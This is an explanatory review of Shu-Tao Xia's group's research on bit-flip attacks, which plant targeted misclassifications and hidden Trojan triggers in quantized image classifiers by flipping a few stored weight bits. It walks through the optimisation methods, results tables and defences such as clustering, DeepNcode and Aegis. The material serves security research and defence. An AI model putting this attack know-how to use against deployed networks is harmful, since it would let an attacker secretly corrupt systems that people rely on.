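# Shu-Tao Xia's research on bit-flip attacks against neural network weights

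## How stored weights can be attacked, and what Xia's group set out to do

A bit-flip attack changes the behaviour of a trained neural network by altering a few of the bits in which a computer stores it. A trained image classifier is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, stored in memory as 0s and 1s. An attacker who flips one of these bits changes a weight, and with it the calculation the network performs on every later image. Between 2021 and 2023, Shu-Tao Xia of Tsinghua University co-wrote four papers on how to choose which bits to flip so that a classifier gives a wrong answer picked in advance but otherwise works almost as before.

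Xia is a professor and directs the Institute of Computer Science and Technology at Tsinghua Shenzhen International Graduate School. The school's *Shu-Tao Xia* page lists a mathematics degree and a doctorate in information theory and coding, both from Nankai University. The school's list of Xia's publications also includes a survey of backdoor learning, the study of hidden behaviour planted in networks, so the bit-flip papers are part of a wider line of work.

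The first paper in the series, *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2021), presented an attack on a classifier's answer to one chosen image. Xia was a corresponding author with Baoyuan Wu of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. Both were also corresponding authors on the journal extension, *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022). *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2022) presented a further attack, with Xia as one of three corresponding authors. Jiawang Bai, who did the 2021 work as an intern at Tencent AI Lab, is first author of all three papers. Xia seems to have had a smaller part in the last paper, *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (Dong, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which lists Xia last among eight authors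 and Yiming Li as the corresponding author.

Bai and colleagues justified publishing attacks in the Trojan paper, writing that such attacks need study "in order to recognize their flaws and solve related security risks". The journal version ends with a similar hope that the work will draw attention to the security of deployed models and encourage defences. This justification is common in the field and reasonable, but the effort has gone mostly into attacks. In 2021 Bai and colleagues tested two existing defences and proposed none, and code for all four attacks is public.

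### Data, inputs and weights

An attacker can target a classifier through its training data, its inputs or its stored weights. A backdoor attack adds altered examples to the training set, usually images carrying some pattern, so that the trained network responds to that pattern. An adversarial attack adds faint noise to an input image when the network is used, without changing the network itself. A weight attack changes the stored weights after training, on the device where the model runs. Bai and colleagues argue in the journal version that this makes it hard to notice, because it leaves no trace in the training data or the training process.

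Changing weights is also harder to do well than changing an input image. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fault Sneaking Attack* that noise added to one image affects only that image, whereas a changed weight is used to classify every image. The attacker also has more to search through, because a network usually has far more weights than an image has pixels. Most of the technical effort in this literature goes into limiting the side effects on other images.

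### What a flipped bit does to a weight

Developers often quantize a network before they deploy it: they round each weight to a small integer, here of 4 or 8 bits, and store one step size per layer by which the machine multiplies the integers. This saves memory and speeds up the calculation. The integers use two's complement, the standard way of writing signed whole numbers in binary, in which the top bit counts as negative. For a weight in layer *l* with *Q* bits, from *v_Q* at the top to *v_1* at the bottom, Xia's group use the formula

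$$h(v) = \left(-2^{Q-1} v_Q + \sum_{i=1}^{Q-1} 2^{i-1} v_i\right)\cdot \Delta^l$$

where Δ^l is the step size. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, set the step by dividing the largest weight in the layer by the largest positive integer available, which is 127 for 8 bits. If the largest weight is 1.27, the step is 0.01, and the stored integer 5 means a weight of 0.05. Its bits are 00000101. A single flip can then have very different effects:

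| Bit flipped | Stored bits | Integer | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 00000101 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Lowest (worth 1) | 00000100 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Seventh (worth 64) | 01000101 | 69 | 0.69 |
| Sign bit (worth −128) | 10000101 | −123 | −1.23 |

The number of flips is therefore a poor guide to how far a weight moves. Changing the stored integer from 0 to −1 moves the weight by only 0.01 but takes eight flips, from 00000000 to 11111111. An attack that makes only small changes to the weights can still require many flips.

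Quantization limits the damage from any one flip, since an 8-bit integer always stays between −128 and 127. Most networks are trained with floating-point weights, and a flip in the exponent of a floating-point number can make a weight astronomically large. Rakin and colleagues found that flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight could wreck ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier. When they quantized the same network to 8 bits and flipped 100 random bits, its accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of photographs, fell by less than one percentage point. To do serious damage to a quantized network, an attacker therefore has to know which bits to flip.

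### What the attacker is assumed to know and do

The usual physical method of flipping the bits is Rowhammer, a fault in memory chips in which repeated access to one row disturbs bits in nearby rows. Yoongu Kim and colleagues demonstrated it in 2014. It matters for security because it lets a program corrupt data it has no permission to write.

In the 2021 experiments, Xia's group assumed such faults rather than carrying them out. Their white-box attacker knows the network's architecture, all of its weights and where each weight lies in memory, and can flip any chosen bit exactly. Dong and colleagues later acknowledged that assuming such exact flips is generous to the attacker. The attacker also has a small set of ordinary labelled images, 128 for CIFAR-10 (a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes) and 512 for ImageNet. The attacker has no access to the training data or the training process,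 except in the 2023 attack, where the attacker trains the model.

These are strong assumptions, though the group inherited them. Zhao and colleagues defended the white-box setting as the most stringent standard for assessing robustness. That makes sense for a defender who wants to know the worst case, but the setting is much less useful for estimating how likely an attack is.

Three numbers measure the result of an attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the altered model puts in the attacker's chosen class. Clean accuracy after the attack is the altered model's accuracy on ordinary inputs; in 2021 Bai and colleagues excluded the attacked image and the attacker's own sample images when they computed it. The third is the number of bits flipped. No single number is enough to judge an attack. For example, a network that labels every picture "goose" has a perfect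 success rate for that class but low clean accuracy.

The number of bit flips serves as a proxy for the difficulty of an attack. Bai and colleagues argue for keeping it low because physically flipping bits takes time and can leave traces, such as suspicious cache activity, that a monitoring system might detect. But simply counting flips assumes that every bit is equally easy to flip, when in real memory chips the difficulty depends on where the bit is.

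### Earlier searches for the right bits

The oldest weight attacks in the group's comparisons predate the interest in bit flips. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017) proposed two in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network*. One alters a single bias, the constant that a neuron adds to its weighted inputs. The other, the gradient descent attack (GDA), adjusts many parameters until the network assigns the chosen input to a different class. It then reduces the number of changes by repeatedly setting the smallest remaining adjustment to zero and checking that the attack still works.

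In the fault sneaking attack (FSA), Zhao and colleagues framed the task as an explicit optimisation problem. They pick several images and a false label for each, require that a further set of images keep their correct labels, and minimise either the number of altered parameters or the total size of the changes. They solve it with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a constrained problem into simpler steps solved in turn. Their attack lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and by 1.0 on CIFAR, compared with 3.86 and 2.35 for the method of Liu and colleagues. For the networks they used, it could plant only around ten false labels at once. It also works on real-valued parameters, so its objective does not count bit flips, and changing one parameter can require as many as eight, as the step from 0 to −1 shows.

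The 2019 attack by Rakin and colleagues, known as BFA, set off most of the later work on attacking quantized networks. It uses the gradient of the loss, which measures how quickly the network's error grows as each bit changes. In each round, the search goes through the layers one at a time, flips the bit with the largest gradient, records the error and restores the bit. It then repeats the flip that raised the error most and starts the next round. Flipping 13 of ResNet-18's 93 million bits cut its accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. ResNet-50, which has more than twice as many bits, needed 11 flips.

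The attacker cannot choose which wrong answers that attack produces, and a classifier that has begun to guess is easy to notice. Rakin, He and Fan (2019) proposed a less noticeable attack in *TBT*, short for targeted bit Trojan. It makes the network assign any image carrying a small patch, the trigger, to one chosen class. The method first uses gradients to rank the neurons feeding the last layer and picks those that matter most to the chosen class. It then designs a patch that drives those neurons to high values, and retrains the weights leading from them to the chosen class so that patched images are assigned to that class and clean images keep their original classifications. The stored bits that differ before and after retraining are the ones to flip. On CIFAR-10, flipping 84 of 88 million bits sent 92% of patched test images to the target class. The method does not limit the number of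 flips, so the 84 were simply the result of the retraining.

*T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) dropped the trigger and redirected whole classes of unaltered images to other classes. One variant sends every input to a single class. Another sends one class to another without regard for the rest, and a stealthier version of it also tries to preserve the remaining classes. The attack uses the 2019 bit search with a new objective, again flipping one bit per round. With 27 flips, the network classified every ImageNet picture of a hen as a goose. The attack also harmed the other classes, whose accuracy was 59.35%, roughly ten points below what Rakin and colleagues had measured for an untouched 8-bit ResNet-18.

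Bai and colleagues called these searches heuristic, meaning that they follow a plausible rule of thumb instead of solving for the best set of bits as a whole. The criticism is fair, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and a bit can only switch between 0 and 1. The formula for a weight also implies that each bit's gradient is the weight's gradient multiplied by the bit's value, so ranking by size always puts a weight's sign bit ahead of its other seven. That suits an attacker who wants to wreck the network, but one who wants a single wrong answer and no other disturbance may do better with a smaller change to a weight. The search also chooses bits round by round, and in the 2019 experiments it hardly ever reversed an earlier flip, so it could easily miss a pair of bits that work well together but look unpromising separately.

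When Bai and colleagues compared results in 2021, they applied the label "heuristic" to TBT, T-BFA and GDA, but not to FSA, which was already an optimisation method. The group's novelty was therefore to optimise over the bits themselves, with an explicit limit on how many may flip. Heuristic attacks can still be strong, as the example of thirteen flips out of 93 million bits shows.

### Two defences

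Both defences the group tested in 2021 change how a network is built rather than detect an attack in progress. In *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*, He et al. (2020) proposed piece-wise clustering, which adds a training penalty that pushes weights away from zero. It is a looser form of their other proposal, which trains a network whose weights can take only two values. They report that with these countermeasures, BFA needed 19.3 times as many flips to bring a ResNet-20 below 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 480.1 times as many for a VGG-11, a classifier with a different design.

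The likely reason is that flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight always moves it by 128 steps, whatever the weight's size. If most weights in a layer are within five steps of zero, that change is at least 25 times the size of a typical weight. If they are around 60 steps from zero, it is about twice the size. But in the networks that Bai and colleagues trained, this protection, piece-wise clustering, lowered accuracy even before any attack. Accuracy fell from 92.16% to 91.01% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.50% to 63.62% on ImageNet, and the ImageNet drop is a large loss to accept for a network that may never be attacked.

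The alternative is a wider network, with more neurons in each layer, so that each weight contributes less to the result. Bai and colleagues doubled the width of their ResNets, and accuracy without an attack rose to 94.29% and 71.35%. A wider network needs more memory and computation, since doubling both the inputs and outputs of a layer roughly quadruples its weights. Size alone does not seem to protect a network. In the 2019 experiments of Rakin and colleagues, the deeper ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 took slightly fewer flips to break than ResNet-18 did.

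## The 2021 attack: making a model misclassify one chosen image

In 2021, Bai and colleagues published an attack that makes a network assign one chosen image to a wrong class, the target class, picked by the attacker. They called it TA-LBF, for targeted attack with limited bit-flips, and renamed it the single-sample attack (SSA) in the journal version. Without changing the image, the attacker searches for a few bits to flip in the stored weights so that the network puts the image in the target class and classifies other images as before.

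Bai and colleagues let the attacker change only two rows of weights in the network's last layer, the one for the image's true class and the one for the target class. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of numbers called features. Each class has its own row in the last layer, with one weight per feature. The network multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the products to get a score for the class, called a logit, then outputs the class with the highest logit.

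ResNet-18 produces 512 features, so an attack on its 8-bit ImageNet version has 2 × 512 × 8 = 8,192 candidate bits, out of about 93 million in the whole network. Even 8,192 bits are far too many for trial and error, since there are roughly 5 × 10²³ ways to choose seven of them.

### Two losses and a limit on flips

Bai and colleagues measure progress with two losses, numbers that shrink as the attack improves. The first concerns the attacked image. Call its true class *s* and its target class *t*, and let *p_s* and *p_t* be their logits after the flips. Let *m* be the highest logit that any class other than *s* had before the flips. The loss is

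$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \max(m - p_t + \delta,\ 0) + \max(p_s - m + \delta,\ 0)$$

where δ is a safety margin. It reaches zero only when the target's logit is at least δ above *m* and the true class's logit is at least δ below it.

Suppose the true class has a logit of 6, the target 4 and the highest remaining class 5, and the margin is 0.5. Then *m* is 5, each half of the loss is 1.5, and the total is 3. Flipping a bit worth 64 steps in a layer with a step size of 0.01 changes a weight by 0.64. If the feature that this weight multiplies has the value 2.5, the logit changes by 1.6. One such flip in the target's row raises its logit to 5.6, and another in the true class's row lowers that logit to 4.4. The loss is now 0, and the network classifies the image as the target class.

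The loss is stricter than it has to be. If the target's row had a negative weight on that feature, flipping that weight's sign bit would add 1.28 to the weight and 3.2 to the target's logit. The target's logit would then be 7.2 and the true class's 6, so one flip would change the answer. The loss would still be 1.5, because the true class's logit would not have fallen. The solver may therefore use flips to lower the true class's logit when raising the target's would be enough.

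The attacker needs a solver mainly because other images use the same two rows. In the example, any other picture of the true class with a value of 2.5 on the same feature also loses 1.6 from its correct logit. If only the attacked image mattered, the attacker could rank the candidate flips by their effect and take the largest, because a flip in the last layer changes a logit by a fixed amount, whichever other bits flip.

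The second loss, $\mathcal{L}_2$, measures this damage on the attacker's small set of ordinary labelled images, called auxiliary images. It adds up their cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, which grows as the network becomes less sure of the right answers. Let *b* be the original bits of the two rows, written as one long list, and $\hat b$ the bits after the attack. With *C* features and *Q* bits per weight, the whole problem is

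$$\min_{\hat b}\ \mathcal{L}_1(\hat b) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_2(\hat b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat b \in \{0,1\}^{2CQ}, \quad \lVert b - \hat b\rVert_2^2 \le k$$

λ sets how much the other images count, and *k* is the most flips the attacker allows. The squared distance between the two lists equals the number of flips, because each bit that differs adds 1. Since every unknown is 0 or 1, the problem is a binary integer program. The mixed-integer form came later, in the journal version, with the triggered attack.

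### How the solver handles bits

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, changes each number a little at a time, so it does not work directly on bits. One common workaround is to allow any value between 0 and 1, solve that easier problem and round the result. In *ℓp-Box ADMM*, Baoyuan Wu and Ghanem (2016) object that the rounded answer may break the problem's other constraints and need not be even locally optimal. The bit-flip attack, which Wu later co-wrote, uses the method they proposed instead.

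Their method describes the 0/1 points exactly, using two conditions on continuous numbers. For *n* unknowns,

$$\hat b \in \{0,1\}^n \iff \hat b \in [0,1]^n \ \text{ and } \ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat b_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{n}{4}$$

The first condition is a box and the second is a sphere around the box's centre. Inside the box, every coordinate is at most ½ away from ½, so each squared term is at most ¼. The terms can add up to *n*/4 only if each is exactly ¼, which means that every coordinate is 0 or 1.

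With two bits, the box is a square with corners at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and the sphere is the circle through those corners, with a radius of about 0.71. The square lies inside the circle and touches it only at the corners, which are the four possible settings of the two bits.

The solver, ADMM, handles the two conditions separately. It keeps a working list $\hat b$ and two copies, *u₁* in the box and *u₂* on the sphere, and gradually forces all three to agree. The nonnegative variable *u₃* is the unused part of the flip allowance. The solver also keeps running totals *z₁*, *z₂* and *z₃* of how far each condition has been from holding, and penalty weights *ρ₁*, *ρ₂* and *ρ₃*. Each round has three steps.

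It begins by updating the copies:

$$u_1 = P_{\text{box}}\!\left(\hat b + \tfrac{z_1}{\rho_1}\right), \quad u_2 = P_{\text{sphere}}\!\left(\hat b + \tfrac{z_2}{\rho_2}\right), \quad u_3 = \max\!\left(0,\ k - \lVert b - \hat b\rVert_2^2 - \tfrac{z_3}{\rho_3}\right)$$

Here *P* means the nearest point in the box or on the sphere. For the box, the solver sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. For the sphere, it moves the point along the line from the centre until it lies on the sphere. If the working list is (0.9, 0.2) and the running totals are zero, the box copy is also (0.9, 0.2), but the sphere copy is about (1.07, 0.08), which is closer to the corner (1, 0).

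Next, the solver improves the working list with a few steps of gradient descent,

$$\hat b \leftarrow \hat b - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat b}$$

where η is the step size and *L* combines the two attack losses with penalties for disagreeing with the copies or exceeding the flip limit. Finally, it adds the remaining disagreement to the running totals:

$$z_1 \leftarrow z_1 + \rho_1(\hat b - u_1), \quad z_2 \leftarrow z_2 + \rho_2(\hat b - u_2), \quad z_3 \leftarrow z_3 + \rho_3\left(\lVert b - \hat b\rVert_2^2 - k + u_3\right)$$

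The penalty weights start tiny and grow by 1% a round, so early rounds mostly improve the attack and later ones push the numbers towards 0 or 1. In the two runs that Bai and colleagues plot, the combined attack loss drops clearly, then rises slightly, presumably because turning a good fractional answer into actual bits makes it slightly worse.

This method does not guarantee the best set of flips. Wu and Ghanem prove convergence only for quadratic objectives with linear constraints, and only to a local solution. The attack's objective is not quadratic and its gradient step is approximate, so Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee convergence. In practice, their runs settled within the limit of 2,000 rounds. Even so, the attack might sometimes succeed with fewer flips than they report.

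### Results on 1,000 images per dataset

For CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues took each of the ten classes as the target in turn and attacked 100 random images from the other nine. For ImageNet, they picked 50 target classes and attacked 20 images for each. The table shows their results for 8-bit networks; the figures for flips and accuracy are averages.

| Network and accuracy before | Measure | TA-LBF | GDA | T-BFA | FSA |
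| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet, 69.50% | Success | 100% | 100% | 79.3% | 99.7% |
| | Flips | 7.37 | 18.54 | 24.57 | 441.21 |
| | Accuracy after | 69.41% | 69.26% | 68.71% | 69.27% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet, 73.31% | Success | 100% | 100% | 84.5% | 100% |
| | Flips | 69.89 | 197.05 | 363.78 | 1,030.03 |
| | Accuracy after | 73.28% | 73.29% | 73.09% | 73.28% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 92.16% | Success | 100% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
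| | Flips | 5.57 | 26.83 | 9.91 | 185.51 |
| | Accuracy after | 88.20% | 86.73% | 87.56% | 88.38% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, 93.20% | Success | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| | Flips | 7.40 | 21.54 | 14.53 | 253.92 |
| | Accuracy after | 86.06% | 85.51% | 89.83% | 88.80% |

TA-LBF succeeded on every image and used the fewest flips on every network. Results were similar for the 4-bit versions, with 7.96 flips on ResNet-18 and 69.72 on VGG-16 for ImageNet. As a baseline, Bai and colleagues retrained the whole last layer of the 8-bit ResNet-18 with no limit on flips. That changed about 277,000 bits and cut accuracy to 59.33%, so limiting the flips seems to preserve accuracy on other images as well as reduce the attacker's work.

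The comparison somewhat favours TA-LBF, because the other methods were designed for different problems. T-BFA tries to make the network misclassify a whole class of images, which is harder than changing the result for one. GDA and FSA were designed for real-valued weights, and Bai and colleagues had to adapt them. GDA is probably the fairest comparison for the number of flips, but it does not use auxiliary images, which partly explains its lower accuracy on CIFAR-10. Even so, TA-LBF needed well under half as many flips as GDA on all four networks, which is a substantial improvement.

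The exact flip counts deserve less weight because they depend on how the search begins. For the ResNets, Bai and colleagues started with a limit of five flips. They tried up to eight values of λ, halving it after each failure, and doubled the limit if none worked. For one CIFAR-10 target class, they report in the journal version an average of 5.50 flips with a standard deviation of 1.50. Ninety attacks with five flips and ten with ten would produce these figures. The attack seems to usually use every flip it is allowed. If so, the average of 5.57 reflects the starting limit as much as the network, and starting at two or three flips might have produced a lower average.

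VGG-16 on ImageNet took almost ten times as many flips as ResNet-18. Here the search started with a limit of 50 flips, but GDA, which has no such limit, shows a similar gap. Bai and colleagues suggest that one reason is VGG's greater width. Its last layer takes 4,096 features, compared with 512 for ResNet-18.

*Aegis* (2023), a paper on a later defence, only partly reproduced the perfect success rate. It reran the attack with the published code and recommended settings, allowing at most 50 flips. The success rate was again 100% on an undefended ResNet-32 for all four datasets tested, but on VGG-16 it ranged from 51.8% to 81.4%. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the paper gives 57.6% in one comparison and 70.2% in another. The 50-flip limit does not explain the CIFAR-10 result, since Bai and colleagues needed only 7.40 flips on average there. Differences in how the two groups trained their networks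 or ran the search may be responsible.

### How well the attack stays hidden

On ImageNet, average accuracy fell by only 0.06 percentage points across the four networks, which Bai and colleagues take as evidence of stealth. But the attack edits the weights of only two of the 1,000 classes, so the average could hide serious damage to those two. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, about 50 per class, so the drop of 0.09 points on the 8-bit ResNet-18 amounts to about 45 extra errors. These would go unnoticed if they were spread over the whole dataset. If most of them fell on the true class and the target class, which have about 100 images between them, the network would lose much of its accuracy on those two classes, yet the overall average would be the same.

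CIFAR-10 is a harder test because two classes make up a fifth of the data. Accuracy fell by almost 4 points on ResNet-20 and by more than 7 on VGG-16, so misclassifying one chosen image caused roughly 400 and 700 extra errors among the 10,000 test images. Anyone who regularly checked the network on labelled images would probably notice. On VGG-16, T-BFA preserved more accuracy than TA-LBF, at 89.83%, but used about twice as many flips and succeeded slightly less often. Bai and colleagues describe their accuracy on CIFAR-10 as comparable to that of other methods, which is fair for ResNet-20 but generous for VGG-16.

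The margin δ may be part of the problem. Bai and colleagues set it to 10 on CIFAR-10 but started at 3 on ImageNet, raising it to 10 only when an attack failed. A large margin pushes the two logits much further apart than is needed to change the answer, which also affects other images. Using more auxiliary images helps, though in their tests the benefit was greatest below about 200. They also found that raising the success rate with around ten flips could reduce accuracy significantly, and they call doing so while preserving accuracy an open problem.

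The attack is also slow to compute. On CIFAR-10, finding the bits for one image took 113 seconds on average, compared with 0.67 seconds for GDA. On ImageNet, the times were 223 and 62 seconds. Bai and colleagues consider this tolerable for a single image, and they are probably right, because the attacker can do the calculation before touching the victim's memory. According to *Aegis*, physically flipping one bit takes tens or hundreds of seconds. At ten seconds per flip, the 21 flips that TA-LBF saves over GDA on ResNet-20 would save 210 seconds, which is more than the extra computing time.

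### Attacks on defended networks

Bai and colleagues repeated the attack on 8-bit ResNets with each of the two defences from 2020: piece-wise clustering, which pushes weights away from zero, and doubling the network's width. TA-LBF still succeeded on every image. The table shows how many bits each attack flipped against these defences.

| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Clustering | Double width |
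| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | TA-LBF | 5.57 | 18.93 | 8.79 |
| | GDA | 26.83 | 52.76 | 48.96 |
| | T-BFA | 9.91 | 45.51 | 17.91 |
| ImageNet | TA-LBF | 7.37 | 51.11 | 8.48 |
| | GDA | 18.54 | 107.59 | 20.01 |
| | T-BFA | 24.57 | 273.56 | 40.23 |

With clustering, the attack needed three to seven times as many flips. The ImageNet figure of 51.11 may partly reflect where the search began, since Bai and colleagues started it at 50 flips instead of five. Still, the defence does seem to work to some extent, because GDA's count rose almost sixfold with no such starting point. Strengthening the clustering soon stopped helping. On CIFAR-10, a penalty five times as strong raised the number of flips needed to 25.52 and reduced the network's accuracy before any attack to 88.03%. Doubling that penalty lowered accuracy by more than two further points, and the number of flips fell to 24.60.

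Widening a network did little to protect it against TA-LBF. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed 12.29 flips on a network three times as wide, but only 8.37 on one four times as wide. Width is therefore probably not the only feature of VGG-16's design that makes it so much harder to attack on ImageNet.

Later researchers tried changing how the computer stores each weight. In *DeepNcode*, Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024) ran TA-LBF and two other attacks thousands of times and found that about 80% of the changes to 8-bit weights involved the top bit. They therefore replace each stored weight with a longer code word, chosen so that weights differing only in the top bit have code words that differ in many places. For 4-bit weights, changing the top bit then takes seven or eight flips instead of one. Across the attacks they tested, the number of flips needed rose by up to 7.6 times for 4-bit networks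 and 12.4 times for 8-bit ones. The method leaves accuracy unchanged and requires no retraining, but the weights take up at least 50% more memory. It also assumes the attacker cannot tamper with the program that decodes them.

Another defence, *Aegis*, exploits the fact that TA-LBF changes only the last layer. It attaches small extra classifiers to the earlier layers and, for each image, randomly selects a few that may give the prediction. When one of them does, the flipped bits have no effect on the result. With at most 50 flips, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 6.3% on ResNet-32 and from 57.6% to 0.3% on VGG-16, while the networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. Against two other defences, which reduce weights or neuron outputs to single bits, the attack had a 100% success rate on both networks.

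An attacker who knows about the extra classifiers can include them in the losses and flip bits in their last layers too. Against this adapted attack, the defence was much weaker on CIFAR-10, where the attack's success rate recovered to 60.8% on ResNet-32 and 50.3% on VGG-16. On the other three datasets, the success rate ranged from 10.2% to 44.8%.

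## The 2022 attacks: hidden behaviour set off by a trigger

The 2021 attack changes the network's answer for one image, so an attacker who wants a second image misclassified has to find and flip more bits. In 2022, Bai and colleagues presented two attacks that work on any image once the attacker adds a trigger to it. The altered network is meant to put every image with the trigger in the target class and classify all other images as before. Their example is a self-driving car that reads any road sign with the trigger as a stop sign.

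An attacker of this kind has to choose which bits to flip and what the trigger looks like. TBT, the earlier attack by Rakin and colleagues, designs the trigger first and looks for the bits afterwards. In the journal version, which appeared online in 2022 and in print in 2023, Bai and colleagues choose both together:

$$\min_{\hat b,\,q}\ \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_1(\phi(D_1;q),t;\hat b) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_2(D_2;\hat b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat b \in \{0,1\}^{V},\ d_H(b,\hat b) \le k$$

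*D₁* holds the images that the attacker wants in the target class *t*, and *D₂* holds ordinary images whose classifications should stay the same. The function φ alters the images in *D₁* according to *q*, a list of numbers that describes the trigger. *V* is the number of bits the attacker may consider, and *d_H* counts how many of them differ from the originals. The bits must be 0 or 1 but *q* can vary continuously, so this is a mixed-integer program. The single-sample attack is the special case in which *D₁* is one image and φ does not change it, which removes *q* and leaves the binary problem of 2021.

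The 2021 solver needs one addition. Each time it adjusts its working list of bits, it also moves *q* a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.

### A patch learned together with the flips

In the triggered-samples attack (TSA), the trigger is a square patch in the bottom right corner. A mask *m* is 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, so the altered image is

$$\phi(x;q) = (1-m)\otimes x + m\otimes q$$

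where ⊗ multiplies pixel by pixel. The patch simply overwrites part of the picture, and *q* holds its colours. $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the cross-entropy on patched images with the target class treated as the right answer. $\mathcal{L}_2$ is the cross-entropy on the same images without the patch, with their true labels.

Because images from every class must end up in the target class, the attacker may now change the whole last layer instead of two rows. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, that raises the number of candidate bits from 8,192 to about 4.1 million.

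The table compares TSA with TBT on 8-bit networks. Both attacks use patches of 10×10 pixels on CIFAR-10, about a tenth of the image, and 40×40 on ImageNet, about 3%. The figures are averages over ten target classes for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet.

| Network and accuracy before | Attack | Success | Flips | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet, 69.50% | TSA | 95.63% | 3.4 | 69.45% |
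| | TBT | 94.99% | 605.4 | 65.99% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet, 73.31% | TSA | 99.85% | 164.6 | 72.89% |
| | TBT | 97.48% | 4,631.0 | 73.01% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 92.16% | TSA | 96.06% | 4.5 | 88.09% |
| | TBT | 85.60% | 63.7 | 87.52% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, 93.20% | TSA | 95.59% | 6.6 | 92.04% |
| | TBT | 47.65% | 602.7 | 78.30% |

Misclassifying almost every image with 3.4 flips is striking, especially as the single-sample attack needed 7.37 flips on the same network to misclassify just one. On ImageNet, Bai and colleagues allowed 50 flips for ResNet-18 and 500 for VGG-16, and the attack left most of them unused, so the starting limit does not explain the low count. The comparison with TBT somewhat favours TSA, because TBT limits how many weights it changes but does not explicitly limit how many bits it flips.

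The results behind these averages varied widely by target class. On CIFAR-10, getting images classified as class 2 took two flips and left accuracy at 92.01%. For class 5, it took seven flips and cut accuracy to 78.30%, a drop that would be easy to notice.

A baseline that optimises the same two losses with no limit on flips did worse on ResNet-18 for ImageNet, with 73.38% success after 961.8 flips. Removing the limit cannot make the best available solution worse on the attacker's own 512 sample images, so the baseline must have overfitted those images or settled on a poor solution. If the cause was overfitting, limiting the flips helps the attack work on new images as well as making it easier to carry out.

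### A trigger that is hard to see

TBT's trigger, a coloured square, is easy to spot. Bai and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to recognise TBT's images from heatmaps of the regions that most influence the network's answer, and the classifier was right 98.0% of the time on ImageNet. Making the square semi-transparent hides it better but weakens the attack. TBT's success rate on ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 fell from 90.2% to 56.6%. The hardly perceptible Trojan (HPT) instead spreads small changes over the whole image.

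It begins by adding the same noise pattern δ to every image. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the noise may change each value by at most ε = 0.04, or about 10 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

The attack then shifts the pixels slightly, using a flow field *f* that is also the same for every image. For each pixel *i* of the new image, the field gives a position $(u^{(i)}, v^{(i)})$ in the noisy image from which to take the value. That position usually falls between pixels, so the value is a weighted average of the four nearest ones:

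$$\hat x^{(i)} = \sum_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{N}(u^{(i)},v^{(i)})} \left(x^{(p)}+\delta^{(p)}\right)\left(1-|u^{(i)}-u^{(p)}|\right)\left(1-|v^{(i)}-v^{(p)}|\right)$$

If a pixel has the value 0.5, its right-hand neighbour has the value 0.9, and the field points 0.3 of a pixel to the right, the new value is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62. A limit κ on $\mathcal{F}(f)$, which adds up the differences between the shifts of neighbouring pixels, keeps the field smooth. $\mathcal{F}(f)$ is zero when the whole picture moves by the same amount, so the limit allows a small uniform shift but prevents visible bending, which people notice more readily.

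The attack then has two losses, much like those of TSA. $\mathcal{L}_{cle}$ is the cross-entropy on clean images with their true labels, and $\mathcal{L}_{tro}$ is the cross-entropy on images with the trigger, with the target class as the right answer. The full problem is

$$\min_{\delta,\,f,\,\hat b}\ \mathcal{L}_{cle}(\hat b) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{tro}(\delta,f,\hat b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon,\ \ \mathcal{F}(f) \le \kappa,\ \ \hat b \in \{0,1\}^{V},\ \ d_H(b,\hat b) \le k$$

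where γ sets the weight of the trigger's success and $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change the noise makes to any value. As in TSA, only bits in the last layer may change. The solver first improves the noise and the flow field alone for 500 to 1,000 rounds, which makes the later search more stable, and then optimises them together with the bits. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the computation took about 38 minutes on one graphics card. The attacker does it once, and adding the finished trigger to an image takes a few millionths of a second.

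### HPT's results and the comparison with ProFlip

With class 0 as the target, HPT made ResNet-18 assign 95.2% of ImageNet images to that class after 10 bit flips, while accuracy on clean images fell from 69.5% to 68.6%. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 94.1% of images with 12 flips in ResNet-18 and on 91.1% with 6 flips in VGG-16, and each network lost only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. The weakest result was on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where 26 flips in VGG-16 achieved a 78.0% success rate and accuracy fell from 96.3% to 94.2%.

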